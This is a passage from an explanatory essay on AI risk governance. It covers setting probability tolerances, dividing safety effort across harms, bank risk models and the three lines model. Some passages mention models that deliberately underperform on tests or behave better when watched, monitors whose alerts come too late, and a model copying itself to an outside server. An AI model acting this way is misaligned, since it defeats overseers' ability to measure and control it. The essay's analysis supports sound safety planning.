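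A fixed baseline prevents the first problem. OpenAI measures a model's help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, and for new kinds of weapon Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Compared with the market before the first of the 20 releases, the industry would have made catastrophe almost seven times as likely by the last one, which is more than a slight increase. However, a fixed baseline doesn't settle what the fifth company should do about the other four.

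Industrial safety has a milder version of this problem. HSE's limit applies to each site separately, and Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites in the late 2000s. If every site had been at the limit, the country would have expected an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years.

A company can use the marginal figure to judge whether withholding its model would make anybody safer, but not to decide whether the risk to the public is tolerable. Anthropic's 2026 policy change allows it to rely partly on marginal risk, but the company has promised to report the absolute risk from its models too, and to admit when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a reasonable safeguard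 against using the argument too casually, though the board faces the same competitive pressure as the chief executive.

### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

All of these calculations require probabilities, and many people doubt that anybody can honestly supply them for loss of control. xAI says the probabilities of particular scenarios are difficult to predict directly. Nuclear regulators have faced the same objection. In its document on the risks of nuclear power stations, HSE recalled that many experts had thought such risks too uncertain to quantify and too hard for most people to grasp. HSE went ahead because it believed the public should have an accurate account of the dangers and how the industry controlled them.

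The comparison with nuclear engineering is limited. Nuclear engineers could measure how often a pump or a valve failed, and those parts worked the same way whether or not anyone was inspecting them. An AI model may behave better when it is being tested, which makes its failure rate harder to measure.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) that any list of dangerous scenarios will be incomplete in ways that could be fatal. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, and a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on them, so reassuring results are least trustworthy for the most capable models.

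They conclude that developers should publish an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more. A 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or a 0.2% chance, so a guess that is right to within a factor of ten is still useful. They would accept a statement such as "a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways we have not anticipated", which covers unknown dangers without naming them. They also want developers to estimate how likely they are to miss a dangerous ability in testing and how reliable their safeguards are.

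Collman and colleagues suspect that developers avoid giving numbers because honest ones would show how reckless it is to continue. That may be true of some companies, but developers who don't know the numbers would also avoid giving them. The more practical worry is that a director who reads "0.2%" in a report may mistake a guess for a measurement, and that a manager who wants to release the model can keep adjusting the assumptions until the estimate is low enough.

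Giving an estimate as a range makes it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and experts put the chance of each, given the ones before it, at between 1% and 10%. The chance of all four is then between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. As with frequent harms, the developer should compare its tolerance with the top of the range. Here it would meet a tolerance of one in 1,000 but couldn't claim to meet a tolerance of one in 100 million, because only the most optimistic estimate is that low.

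Campos and colleagues suggest estimating each step with the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, read one another's reasoning and then revise. They would ask the experts narrow questions, such as which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into an S&P 500 company. Experts can debate that using evidence, and the developer can then test its model on the task.

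Choosing between the median and the average of experts' estimates can change the result a thousandfold, which is more than most safety tests could. If nine experts put the yearly chance of losing control of a model at one in a million and the tenth puts it at one in 100, the median is one in a million but the average is about one in 1,000. The average is the right figure for expected harm, because the tenth expert may be correct, but it depends almost entirely on which experts the company invites. A company should therefore publish the individual estimates, with or without names, and somebody other than the head of the product should choose the experts.

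Nuclear power and aviation have well-developed methods for modelling risk. Event trees start with something going wrong and follow what could happen next, and fault trees start with the disaster and work backwards to its causes. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have begun to adapt such methods to advanced AI, but that the work is still limited.

The methods suit misuse better than loss of control. For misuse, a developer can estimate how many people ask for help with weapons, hire testers to measure how often its filters fail, and check whether novices do better in a laboratory with a model's advice. For loss of control, it has to estimate whether a model has harmful aims, whether it would act on them, and whether it would get past the monitor. Staff can measure the model's ability to get past the monitor by ordering it to try and counting how often it succeeds, provided that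 it really tries. The other two depend on what happens inside the model, for which current methods give only partial evidence.

Safety cases are another way to deal with the uncertainty. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't break out of its test environment, that the monitor would catch it if it tried, and that staff could shut it down in time. Collman and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic description of a safety case as "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe". Few safety cases for AI could provide such a bound, and the directors would still have to ask how often such arguments turn out to be wrong. But a safety case gives critics specific claims to test, which a bare figure like 0.2% does not. An outsider who doubts that anyone could shut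 the model down at three in the morning can ask for a demonstration.

So the objection justifies wide ranges and considerable modesty, but not leaving out a number, because a developer that runs the model accepts the risk whether or not it states one.

The imaginary developer could now replace "the small risk that they missed something" with a figure: at the top of its experts' range, a chance of no more than one in 1,000 a year that its model makes a mass killing possible. A newspaper would probably point out that Britain tolerates a smaller chance from a chemical plant that might kill 50 people. The directors might reply that the model will also speed up medical research, or lower the figure and delay the release. Either way, the people exposed to the danger could take part in the argument about how much of it they should have to live with.

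## Dividing effort between the two kinds of harm

The imaginary developer now has tolerances for unfair hiring scores, scams and mass killing, and it could set one for loss of control in the same way. A tolerance defines how much harm is too much, but not how many of the ten engineers a team gets. The developer could use one of three rules to divide them. It could put each hour of work wherever it removes the most expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, summed over outcomes. It could limit the harm in a bad year, separately for each kind of harm. Or it could cap the probability of an irreversible catastrophe and use expected harm to divide whatever effort is left.

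### Following the expected harm

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the answers can differ. The ten engineers and their computers can do 100 units of work in the eight weeks before the release. The directors score all harms in points so they can compare them. Without any safety work, they expect 100 points of harm from bias and 200 from misuse in the year after the release. They put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at one in 10,000 and its severity at a million points, which adds another 100 expected points.

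Each unit of work removes roughly 5% of the remaining harm for bias, 3% for misuse and 1% for loss of control, where progress is hardest. After x units of work, H·e^(−kx) points of harm remain, where H is the harm at the start and k is 0.05, 0.03 or 0.01.

The first unit would remove about 6 points from misuse, 5 from bias or 1 from loss of control, so it goes to misuse. After six units there, another unit would remove as much harm from bias as from misuse, so the two teams share the units that follow. Loss of control gets nothing until those teams have received 92 units between them, when another unit for either would remove only one point. It then gets about five of the last eight. The final split is 33.2 units for bias, 61.5 for misuse and 5.3 for loss of control, and expected harm falls from 400 points to 145.

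Loss of control accounts for 95 of those 145 points but receives the least work, because the rule directs effort to where it does the most good, which is not necessarily where the problem is biggest.

The split depends on numbers nobody knows well. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, loss of control gets 85.4 units, misuse 11.4 and bias 3.2. That single change cuts the bias team's work by nine-tenths, and experts on loss of control can easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. The estimate that a unit of work removes 1% of the risk from loss of control is just as uncertain. If the figure were 2%, loss of control's share would rise from 5 units to 22. The developer can check the 5% estimate for bias by rerunning its paired job applications after each fix, but it has no such check for loss of control.

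The division also depends on the points themselves. If the directors decide that unfair rejections are twice as bad as they first thought, bias starts at 200 points and loss of control gets nothing. Better testing can't settle how many points a harm should get, because that is a judgement about how much different people's suffering matters.

The smooth curve is also a simplification. A half-built monitor may catch nothing, so the first 20 units spent on it could remove no harm. A manager who compared one unit at a time would never start building it, so comparing whole projects is better.

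### Banks that added everything up

Banks have tried something similar, with the advantage that they could measure every loss in money. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of people, processes and systems, or from outside events, such as card fraud, botched payments, a rogue trader or a flooded office. Under the Basel II rules of 2006, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses. A typical model estimated how many losses of each type would occur in a year and how large each would be, then simulated many years and added up the losses in each, combining everyday fraud and rare disasters in one total. The bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in 99.9% of those years.

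The difficulty is how slowly very large losses become rarer as their size increases. In the simplest model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest loss counted and α is the tail index. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely to be exceeded, and the biggest losses add little to the average. If α is 1, it is only ten times less likely to be exceeded. Losses between €1 million and €10 million then add as much to the average as losses between €100,000 and €1 million, and the same is true of each larger tenfold band, so the average grows without limit as larger losses are included. If α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it.

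Losses at real banks seemed to follow this pattern. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a 2004 analysis of loss data that the Basel Committee collected from banks in eight lines of business. The tail indices ran from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1, the range in which the average is infinite. Only two were clearly below 1 by the usual statistical standard, so the evidence was only suggestive. Other researchers have found similar tail indices for losses from cyber incidents and for the sizes of frauds within firms, which is relevant to anyone who plans to average the harm from misuse.

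No bank can lose an infinite amount of money. Chen and Wang point out that an analyst can therefore put an upper bound on losses, but that the answer may then depend on the bound. With a smallest loss of €10,000 and a tail index of 0.7, the average loss is about €1 million if the analyst counts any loss above €1 billion as €1 billion. Raising the bound to €10 billion doubles the average without any change in the data.

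In 2006, as banks were adopting the models, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin drew attention to these problems in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. They described a "one loss causes ruin" problem, in which a single loss outweighs everything else the bank has suffered. If one line of business has an infinite average loss, so does the whole bank, however carefully it has measured losses in the other seven. The model's estimate can depend almost entirely on a guess about the rogue trader, even when the data include every stolen card.

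Regulators abandoned the models about ten years later. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. It did not mention heavy tails, but a method cannot produce comparable results if one analyst's choice of bound gives twice another's answer. As part of a wider retreat from internal models, the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) restricted their use for other risks.

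The replacement is a formula that starts from a measure of the bank's income and adjusts the result using 15 times the bank's average yearly losses over the past ten years, according to BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019). A single loss of €100 million therefore adds €150 million to that part of the calculation for ten years. The United States has been slower to switch, and on 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its version of the rules, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported.

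The draft formula was simple, but Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested it on hypothetical and realistic banks and found that it responded poorly when a bank's risks changed. It would mislead an AI developer about loss of control, because a formula based on the past ten years of losses would assign no effort to a catastrophe that has never happened.

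Because the developer can't rely on its past losses or safely combine all its harms into one total, its remaining option is to treat the catastrophic harms separately.

### Capping the worst years

One way to do that is to limit expected shortfall, the average loss in a set share of cases at the bad end, such as the worst 1%. If the catastrophe happens in one of 10,000 possible versions of next year, the worst 1% is 100 versions. Their average harm is a million points divided by 100, or 10,000 points, while the average over all the versions is 100 points.

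Banks have instead often used value at risk, the loss that only a given share of cases exceed. For loss of control, the 1% value at risk is zero, because well over 99% of the versions contain no catastrophe. A developer that set its limit on value at risk could meet that limit without doing anything about loss of control.

Frequent harms also have bad years, though less extreme ones. In the worst 1% of years, bias might cause 130 points of harm and misuse 600, because somebody finds a new way past the misuse filter. The directors decide to halve both figures, along with the 10,000 for loss of control, to 65, 300 and 5,000. Halving a harm takes (ln 2)/k units of work, so bias needs 13.9 units, misuse 23.1 and loss of control 69.3. The total is 106.3 units, which exceeds the company's 100.

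The company can't keep all three promises just by dividing the work better. It could bring in more staff or delay the release by half a week, since the team does 12.5 units a week. It could also loosen a tolerance. Raising the limit for loss of control from 5,000 points to about 5,320 would close the gap, as would raising the limit for bias from 65 to 89. Any of these options is better than discovering after the release that one team ran out of time, which is probably what would happen at a company without limits.

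However, expected shortfall has the same problem the banks faced. If the tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite, the average of the worst 1% of losses is infinite too, and no amount of work can bring it under a cap. The developer can still ask how likely the harm is to exceed some catastrophic level, because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Capping the probability of catastrophe

Suppose the directors decide that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control must be at most one in 20,000, half of what it is now. As before, that takes 69.3 units. The remaining 30.7 go where they remove the most expected harm: 9.2 to bias and 21.5 to misuse.

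| Rule | Bias | Misuse | Loss of control | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the most expected harm (catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000) | 33.2 | 61.5 | 5.3 | 145 |
| The same rule (catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000) | 3.2 | 11.4 | 85.4 | 653 |
| Halve the harm in the worst years of each kind | 13.9 | 23.1 | 69.3 | 200 |
| Cap catastrophe at 1 in 20,000, then remove the most expected harm | 9.2 | 21.5 | 69.3 | 218 |

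The cap leaves 218 points of expected harm instead of 145. Harm from bias rises from 19 points to 63 and harm from misuse from 32 to 105, while harm from loss of control falls from 95 to 50. Directors who vote for the cap should know that more people will lose jobs and savings as a result.

With effort divided this way, another unit of work on bias or misuse would remove 3.15 points of frequent harm, while another unit on loss of control would remove only 0.5 points of catastrophic harm. The company has therefore treated a point of catastrophic harm as about six times as important as a point of frequent harm. A director might defend this weighting by arguing that nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe or learn from it and try again, but one who finds it absurdly high should ask for a looser cap.

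In this example the two caps on loss of control are equivalent, because an expected shortfall of 5,000 points and a chance of one in 20,000 describe the same risk. If the estimated severity of the catastrophe rises tenfold, its probability must be ten times lower to meet the cap on expected shortfall, but the cap on probability stays the same until the directors revise it.

Now suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at one in 1,000. Reducing it to the cap of one in 20,000 would take 300 units, or 24 weeks of the whole team's time, with nobody working on bias or misuse. If all 100 available units went to loss of control, the chance would still be 3.7 in 10,000, more than seven times the cap. No division of the effort is acceptable in this case, so the company should not release the model. The expected-harm rule would not show this, because it always produces a division, however bad the result.

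### Controls that come too late

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, combine these caps in a mathematical theory. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. They start from the formula banks use for expected loan losses, which multiplies the chance that the borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would then lose and the size of the loan. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach, meaning how many accounts, records or machines it can affect. Severity is lower if staff are likely to notice and reverse the action in time.

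The probability of harm grows with the length of a task. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of doing harm at each step has a 1.2% chance over 12 steps and an 11% chance over 120. So the developer can also spend effort on reducing the number of steps between human checks.

Estimating the three factors on ordinary days and multiplying the averages understates the expected loss, because someone who hijacks an agent makes it more likely to do harm, hides the harm from reviewers and widens the agent's access, all at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected financial loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Only 3% of sessions involved an attack, but attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters for illustration, so the pattern matters more than the figures.

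In this version, a risk appetite statement is a set of acceptable outcomes. An outcome belongs to the set if the expected shortfall for each kind of harm is below its own cap and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe is below another. The developer then looks for the cheapest mix of safeguards that gets it into the set. It doesn't have to say how many leaked medical records are worth one lost dollar, so it avoids the most arbitrary step in the points system. But someone still has to choose the caps, and meeting a strict cap on one harm uses effort that could have reduced another, so choosing the caps implicitly compares the harms.

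For harms that shrink smoothly with effort, the work needed to meet a cap B is (1/k)·ln(H/B), which gives the 69.3 units above. The formula also gives each cap a shadow price, the effort the company would save by loosening the cap slightly. In the plan to halve all three harms, accepting one more expected point from loss of control would save about 2 units of work. One more point from bias would save 0.4, and one more from misuse 0.33. Directors can use these figures to compare how much effort loosening each cap would save, although the cap that would save the most may well be the one they should keep.

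A shadow price can also be zero. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the company would have saved nothing by loosening its limit on catastrophe, because the cap on financial losses already required stricter prevention than that limit did. They warn that this result could reverse with other parameters.

Nagaraj and Lee's main result concerns harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a company has an agent that can send payments the company can't recall. The company can have staff review the agent's actions, make mistakes easier to reverse, or remove the agent's power to send such payments. In the example, each disastrous payment is at least $50,000, and the chance of one in a session is about 0.6%. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least about $30,000, but the directors accept only $2,500. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of review or reversal can bring the loss down to that limit,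 so the company has to take away some or all of the agent's power to make these payments.

The proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible payment, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The paper acknowledges this and shows that the result weakens if review stops some payments. If reviewers catch 90% of them, the worst-case average in the simulation falls from $148,000 to about $15,000, still six times what the directors accept. To meet the directors' limit, reviewers would have to catch more than 98%. A good enough check before each payment would make review sufficient, but review of that kind is hard to distinguish from prevention.

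It is still useful to ask whether a safeguard acts before or after the step that nobody can reverse. An alert that takes half an hour won't stop a model that needs five minutes to copy itself to an outside server. A network rule that blocks the connection would, and it might take one engineer an afternoon to set up. If the imaginary developer puts its 69.3 units into a monitor that is always half an hour late, the real chance of catastrophe may hardly change. The table above will then be wrong about the risk that matters most.

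As with harmful replies, a low rate can still produce a large total. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that a limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 catastrophes a year at a company that runs a million sessions a year. The company also can't count on failures in different places to average out, because every copy of a model shares the same faults. In the simulation, protection against a one-in-100 loss cost $153 per agent for 256 independent agents and $782 per agent when all of them ran on one model.

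### Safeguards that serve several harms

So far, each unit of work has counted toward reducing only one harm. But some safeguards reduce several harms, which can make a plan feasible when it would otherwise exceed the available effort.

The plan to halve all three harms needed 106.3 units, including 69.3 for loss of control. Suppose those 69.3 units go into a monitor that also catches some criminals, and that each unit spent on it is a sixth as effective against misuse as a unit spent on the filter. When the monitor has halved the risk from loss of control, it has also cut misuse by 29%. The filter then needs only 11.6 units instead of 23.1, which brings the whole plan down to 94.7. The company can release on time with about five units to spare.

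To find such savings, the developer should list its possible safeguards, estimate how each one affects every harm, and assign people to safeguards rather than to harms. If it first gives each harm its own budget, the misuse team has no reason to help fund a monitor that mostly reduces another team's risk.

The broadest evidence on which safeguards reduce both kinds of harm comes from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). In this survey, 76 experts judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information did best overall, with 70% to 91% agreeing, depending on the risk. Majorities also agreed for all four risks on two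 measures taken before a model's release, risk assessments (70% to 86%) and independent audits (62% to 87%).

Other measures were much more specific to one kind of harm. Three-quarters of the experts thought that restricting a model's capabilities, such as its ability to act on its own or use tools, would reduce the threat from weapons, but only a third thought it would reduce bias. For checking customers' identities, the figures were 70% and 39%.

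These percentages don't give us the missing values of k. An expert who agrees that audits work has not said whether they remove 5% of the harm or 50%, or what they cost. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well, which is a generous assumption. Only 8% of the sample came from industry, where people are most likely to know what the measures cost. Loss of control was not among the four risks, so the survey can't show whether the measures the experts favoured would help with it.

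The measures with the broadest support also detect problems rather than fix them. An audit might reveal that a model marks down applicants because of their names, but someone then has to retrain the model. A developer that put all its effort into shared measures would have no staff left to reduce the bias it found.

Sharing a safeguard also means that if one monitor guards against both misuse and loss of control, a single fault exposes the company to both at once. A developer that shares safeguards should therefore keep some separate protection for each harm, even if it looks wasteful in the calculations.

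### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A million points is a modest score for a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill millions of people, a director could reasonably score it at a hundred million, and someone who counts the future generations who would never be born could score it vastly higher. This leads to the old objection that, if expected harm is the guide, a large enough disaster can take up all the available effort, however unlikely it is.

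Chen and Wang describe the classic illustration, the St. Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. Almost all of the expected winnings come from runs of heads too long for any player ever to see.

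In the developer's example, the expected-harm rule assigns all 100 units to loss of control, and none to bias and misuse, once the expected harm from loss of control passes about 1,630 points. At a probability of one in 10,000, a severity of just over 16 million points is enough. Somebody who scores the catastrophe at 10^16 points could get the same result with a probability of one in 10 billion, for which no evidence could exist.

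In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed to solve the paradox by valuing each extra dollar less the more the player already has. Applied to harm, this would mean counting the second million deaths for less than the first, which many people would find repugnant. Bernoulli's solution also fails in general because, as Chen and Wang note, one can design another lottery whose prizes grow fast enough to make its value infinite again.

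Ignoring any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, is more practical but easy to abuse. A team could divide one risk into 1,000 separate scenarios, each just under one in a million, and ignore them all, although their combined probability is almost one in 1,000.

Little of the real argument is about tiny probabilities. People who worry about loss of control mostly do so because they think it is fairly likely. A 2% chance of disaster is not far-fetched, and most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. The objection that far-fetched disasters can dominate the calculation because of their size is a good reason to distrust a claimed probability of one in 10 billion, but not to dismiss one of 1 in 50.

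For the cases in between, the developer can set floors, which are minimum reductions in the frequent harms that apply regardless of any estimate of catastrophe. The tolerances for bias and everyday misuse already imply such floors. If the developer must halve both harms, it reserves 37 units for them and has 63 left for loss of control.

Floors add little expected harm when the dispute is over ordinary probabilities. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000 and a severity of a million points, the expected-harm rule leaves 653 points of expected harm, and adding floors raises that to 682, or about 4% more. If the severity is a billion points and the probability is one in 10,000, floors raise expected harm by 44%. Someone who accepts the billion-point estimate will object that the company is sacrificing many lives to make its hiring product fairer.

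The best answer to this person is that if the danger is that large, the company should delay or cancel the release, which protects everybody, including job applicants. Taking the last engineer off bias work and releasing the model in week eight would expose people to both harms. The expected-harm rule makes that look sensible only because it treats the eight-week schedule and the release as fixed.

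The cap on the probability of catastrophe, in turn, protects effort on loss of control. Without the cap, loss of control got five units out of 100, and doubling the score for bias reduced that to none. With both the cap and the floors in place, an exaggerated estimate of either kind of harm can do only limited damage, because the company uses expected harm only to divide the remaining effort.

The imaginary developer would therefore first check whether it can meet the cap at all. If it can, it adds the floors, looks for safeguards that address more than one harm, and assigns the remaining work wherever it removes the most harm. If the shared monitor acts in time, this means 69 units for the monitor, 14 for bias and 12 for the filter. The last five units also go to the filter, where each removes almost 3 points of harm, compared with 2.5 for bias and about 1 for the monitor.

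## Assigning responsibility with the three lines model

The imaginary developer's plan gives 69 of its 100 units of work to a monitor and relies on it to raise alerts in time. The engineers who built the monitor probably believe it does. Their manager wants to release the model in week eight and has little reason to doubt them. If nobody else checks the monitor, the company may not learn that its alerts come too late until a model has escaped.

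Many banks guard against this kind of mistake with the three lines model, which keeps taking, challenging and auditing risk apart.

### Owners, challengers and auditors

The model's origin is unclear. Britain's financial regulator was among the first to describe it, in 2003, and supervisors in many countries adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis. The standard version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, which revised it in 2020. The Institute shortened the name from "three lines of defense" because managing risk also includes taking worthwhile risks.

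The first line is the people who provide a company's products and manage the risks that come with them. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of both.

At the imaginary developer, the head of the hiring product owns the risk of unfair scores. A challenger who knows statistics might ask why the test includes only 50 applicants over sixty, and help design a better one. Months later, an auditor would check whether anyone had asked such questions and whether the product team had acted on the answers.

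Owners and challengers both belong to management, so they normally answer to the chief executive. Auditors answer to the board of directors, which makes it harder for a chief executive to suppress an unwelcome finding. A company can also give its challengers direct access to the board, as banks often do for the chief risk officer. The board can also use findings from outside auditors and regulators.

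The 2020 version of the model lets the same person own some risks and challenge how others are managed. A company with ten safety engineers may have to combine these roles, but managers who need a colleague's help will probably challenge that colleague less forcefully. Auditors must stay independent of management whatever the size of the company.

### Schuett's version for AI companies

In 2023, Jonas Schuett, one of the three researchers who recommended deciding on a level of risk before setting capability thresholds, worked out how AI companies could use the three lines model. He found no sign then that any large technology company or AI laboratory had adopted it, although the large companies had internal auditors.

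In his proposal, ownership starts with the manager of a single product or research project and continues up through management to one executive, such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting the top job between two executives, because each can leave a problem to the other. Owners identify risks, estimate them, build safeguards, follow the law and tell the board how much risk remains.

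A chief risk officer leads the challengers, with help from the legal and compliance staff. They ask whether the safeguards reduce each risk to an acceptable level and whether the company could have got the same result with fewer resources. The head of the hiring product has no particular reason to ask the second question about the three engineers who test for bias, so dividing effort well depends largely on the challengers.

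Schuett mostly advises against giving this job to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, since they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. That advice is debatable, because someone with twenty years in a bank's risk department may run an excellent process and still not know whether a model is failing a test on purpose. A team that mixes risk managers with engineers seems better than either group alone.

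Auditors interview researchers, attend meetings, commission outside tests and look for flaws in the company's policies. They also examine the three lines arrangement itself. Schuett says the large technology companies already have audit teams and would only need to assign some of their members to AI, whereas most laboratories would have to create a team or at least give one person the job.

His case for an internal audit function starts with outside directors, who work part-time and depend on executives for nearly everything they know about the company, including how well those executives are doing. An internal auditor gives them a separate source of information. Outside auditors can help, but they may lack context, the company may withhold sensitive research from them, and they often spend only a few weeks there. Someone who sits in the developer's meetings all year might notice, for example,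 that the bias team quietly dropped one dialect from its tests.

The model could also expose harms that no team covers. Suppose an AI agent is asked to fill a vacancy and, unprompted, advertises a salary that the employer never offered. The misuse team finds no malicious user, so it leaves the case alone. The team that works on loss of control treats it as an ordinary misleading advertisement. Each may assume that the other is dealing with it. If both teams keep written lists of the harms they cover, an auditor who compares the lists would find the gap.

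Schuett admits that these arguments are theoretical, and he found no good study of whether the model reduces risk, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. Carcello and colleagues (2020), for example, compared audited and unaudited units within the same German multinationals and found that managers of the audited units perceived a larger decline in risk. But their sample was only 37 companies, and managers who have just been through an audit may feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

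Making one of its ten engineers an auditor would noticeably slow a small developer. The other nine can do 90 units of work in eight weeks, but the plan with the shared monitor needs about 95 to meet its limits, so the release would slip by roughly three days. If the auditor finds that the monitor's alerts come too late, the audit prevents 69 units of work from being wasted.

### What happened at banks

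Banks provide the longest record of using the three lines model, and the early evidence is unfavorable. Parliament set up the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after traders at several banks manipulated a major interest rate. In 2013, the Commission reported that the model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found blurred responsibilities, a lot of box-ticking, and risk, compliance and audit staff who lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. The Commission wanted banks to assign their most important responsibilities to named senior individuals, so that a regulator would know whom to hold to account.

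A simple calculation shows how three lines can give false security. Suppose a developer's safeguards contain 100 serious faults, and owners, challengers and auditors each find 90% of the faults they look for. Owners miss ten. If the challengers run their own tests, they miss one of those ten, and the auditors will probably catch it. But if the challengers and auditors both work from the owners' test reports, all ten faults remain after all three groups sign off, because the reports don't mention them.

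Arndorfer and Minto listed further weaknesses of the model in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Owners earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Challengers may not understand the business well enough to argue with the people they should challenge, and are often not independent enough of them. During the Wells Fargo scandal, the risk officer for the retail arm reported to the executive who ran it. Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line that would work closely with internal audit.

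Howard Davies, who used to head Britain's financial regulator, and Maria Zhivitskaya reviewed the model in 2018 and were sceptical of adding more lines. Extra lines would complicate the model further, and a standard complaint is already that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody responsible. They knew of no other risk management system that anyone had worked out as carefully. That is a fair reason to use the model but not to rely on it, since they also considered its effectiveness untested.

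The best-known quantitative evidence on the challengers comes from Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), who studied just over 70 listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk function. The index took account of whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

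They measured tail risk as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. This is the expected shortfall from the previous section, applied to share prices. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share performance during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

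Using the previous year's index makes it less likely that a bad year at the bank explains a weak risk function, but it doesn't prove that the risk function made the difference. A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and refuse to buy risky mortgages, in which case a reckless bank would gain very little by only raising its risk officer's salary. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured losses to shareholders, not harm to anyone else. Their index doesn't cover internal audit, so the results can't show that the three lines model as a whole works.

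Even so, the study and the Parliamentary Commission point to the same practical concern about the chief risk officer's standing. An organisation chart can't show whether the officer is able to stop anything. Comparing the officer's pay with the head of product's would be a crude but useful first measure.

### What the EU Code asks for

For severe risks, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to prescribing the three lines model. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to assign four responsibilities. The board or one of its committees oversees the risks. Executives such as the heads of research or product own them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board independent assurance.

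Under the Code, signatories should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code does not specify how much is enough or how a company should divide these resources among harms. Unfair scores from a single hiring product would probably fall outside the chapter.

Outside checks are becoming compulsory too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that the Code requires independent evaluators to take part in testing models, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an auditor can report that a developer broke its published rules, but not necessarily that the rules were too lax.

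### Who does these jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither company uses the terms of the three lines model in its safety framework, but most of the jobs exist in some form.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Own the risk | Product and research teams | Product and research teams |
| Challenge the owners | Safety Advisory Group, for severe risks | Responsible Scaling Officer, for catastrophic risks |
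| Audit from inside | No safety audit team announced | No safety audit team announced |
| Oversee management | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Check from outside | Four groups of embedded assessors | Reviewers of risk reports; a roughly annual review of procedure |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews the evidence on each model that the Preparedness Framework covers and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone they choose, appoints the members for one-year terms and can accept or reject the group's advice. Management can also decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

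In the three lines model, the people who challenge decisions usually advise the managers who make them, so this arrangement is less alarming than it sounds. The greater weakness is that the members review the decisions of the person who appoints them. Some members may also lead the teams that own the risks.

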